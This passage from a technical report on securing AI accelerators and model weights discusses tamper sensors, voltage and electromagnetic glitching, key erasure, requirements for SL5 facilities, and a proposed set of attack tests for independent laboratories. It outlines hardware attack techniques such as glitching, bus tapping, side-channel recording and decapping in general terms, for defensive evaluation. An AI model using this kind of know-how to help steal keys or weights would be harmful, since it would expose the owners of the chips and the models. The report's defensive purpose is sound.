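Sensors can detect an abnormal voltage and stop the chip, as they do in smartcards. An NVIDIA patent describes circuits in separately powered parts of a chip that monitor each other's supply. Buhren and Krachenfels call this promising, but warn that some glitches might cause errors without triggering the sensor. They don't think cryptographically authenticating the commands to the voltage regulator would prevent glitching, because an attacker can replace the regulator. Building the regulator into the chip doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a strong electromagnetic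 pulse can cause errors without touching the power supply.

A chip that detects tampering can erase its keys before the attacker reads them. The drawback is false alarms. Even if each accelerator had one every 1,000 years, a site with 10,000 of them would have about ten a year, and each could interrupt a large training run. The response should therefore depend on the evidence. An odd voltage might justify erasing the session keys and weights, which the owner can load again. If somebody opens the package, erasing the device secret is safer, but it permanently destroys the chip's identity. A chip that has to respond while unplugged also needs a battery.

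Guards and locked rooms work against all four kinds of attack. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bases its facility requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. It requires double doors that admit one person at a time, radio shielding, and two cleared people present for any unescorted access. These measures are expensive, and a laboratory has to plan the building years ahead. Renting from an ordinary cloud provider would rarely be possible.

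A guarded building doesn't stop a dishonest administrator from extracting a key from an AMD CPU bought elsewhere. A laboratory should therefore list the chips it has installed and accept attestation reports only from those. The extracted key would then be useless, even though AMD had certified it.

### The SL5 draft's tamper requirement

Thiergart and colleagues require "comprehensive tamper protection" for every accelerator that handles the most sensitive models. This protection must cover the root of trust, the compute cores, the memory and anywhere else that holds unencrypted data. Chip makers must also guard against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly, because a backdoor in the hardware could bypass every other defence.

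Thiergart and colleagues don't name a product that meets this requirement, and no accelerator in this comparison meets it. The H100 stores weights unencrypted in memory, and its threat model excludes attacks that open the package. ITX leaves links on the board exposed. The proposed secure weight module might qualify, but nobody has built one.

The requirement is also hard to test as written. The draft requires devices that encrypt traffic between buildings to have at least Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, but for accelerators it leaves the choice of mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment. A vendor could add one voltage sensor and claim to comply. A better requirement would state how long the chip must resist an attacker with a given budget and how many sample chips the attacker may destroy.

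### What to ask an independent laboratory

The draft tells organisations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip refuses unsigned firmware. It also calls for physical inspection, including X-rays and electrical tests. A chip can pass all these checks and still be vulnerable to a glitch attack, so a laboratory should also try to attack it.

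| Test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Tap each link on the board while the chip loads keys and weights | Every link that carried unencrypted keys, settings or data |
| Disturb the voltage and clock, and apply electromagnetic pulses, during start-up | Number of attempts, successes, hours and cost of equipment |
| Record power use and radiation while the chip uses its keys | Number of recordings, and how much of each key they revealed |
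| Open the packages of several chips | Secrets recovered, chips destroyed, and whether the chip erased its keys first |
| Trigger each tamper sensor, then run the chip at the limits of its normal temperature and voltage | What the chip erased, how quickly, and how many false alarms occurred |
| Submit certificate requests from a laptop, and replay requests from genuine chips | Whether the vendor issued a certificate |
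| Compare the chip's circuits with the vendor's design | Areas examined, and any differences |

A glitching test that finds no vulnerability means little unless the laboratory reports the number of attempts, because a short test can easily miss a real flaw. In the 2021 study, only 0.035% of all attempts on the Zen 3 chip succeeded, counting attempts made before the researchers had tuned their equipment. At that rate, a laboratory that stopped after 1,000 attempts, or about an hour, would have a 70% chance of seeing no success. After 10,000 attempts, the chance would be 3%.

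The size of the sample matters for tampering in the factory. If a fraction $f$ of the chips contain a backdoor and the laboratory examines $n$ of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of the chips are bad, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including one, and the laboratory would need to sample 299 for a 95% chance. Opening that many accelerators is unrealistic. The laboratory could X-ray or electrically test every chip and open only a few, but X-rays and electrical tests may miss a small change to the circuits. Sampling therefore works well for finding a fault in the whole batch but is likely to miss a few chips that somebody has swapped for one customer.

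The buyer should choose the test sample from its own delivery, because a vendor could send the laboratory specially prepared chips. The laboratory's report should identify the exact chip revision and firmware, name whoever paid for the work, and list any test the vendor refused to allow.
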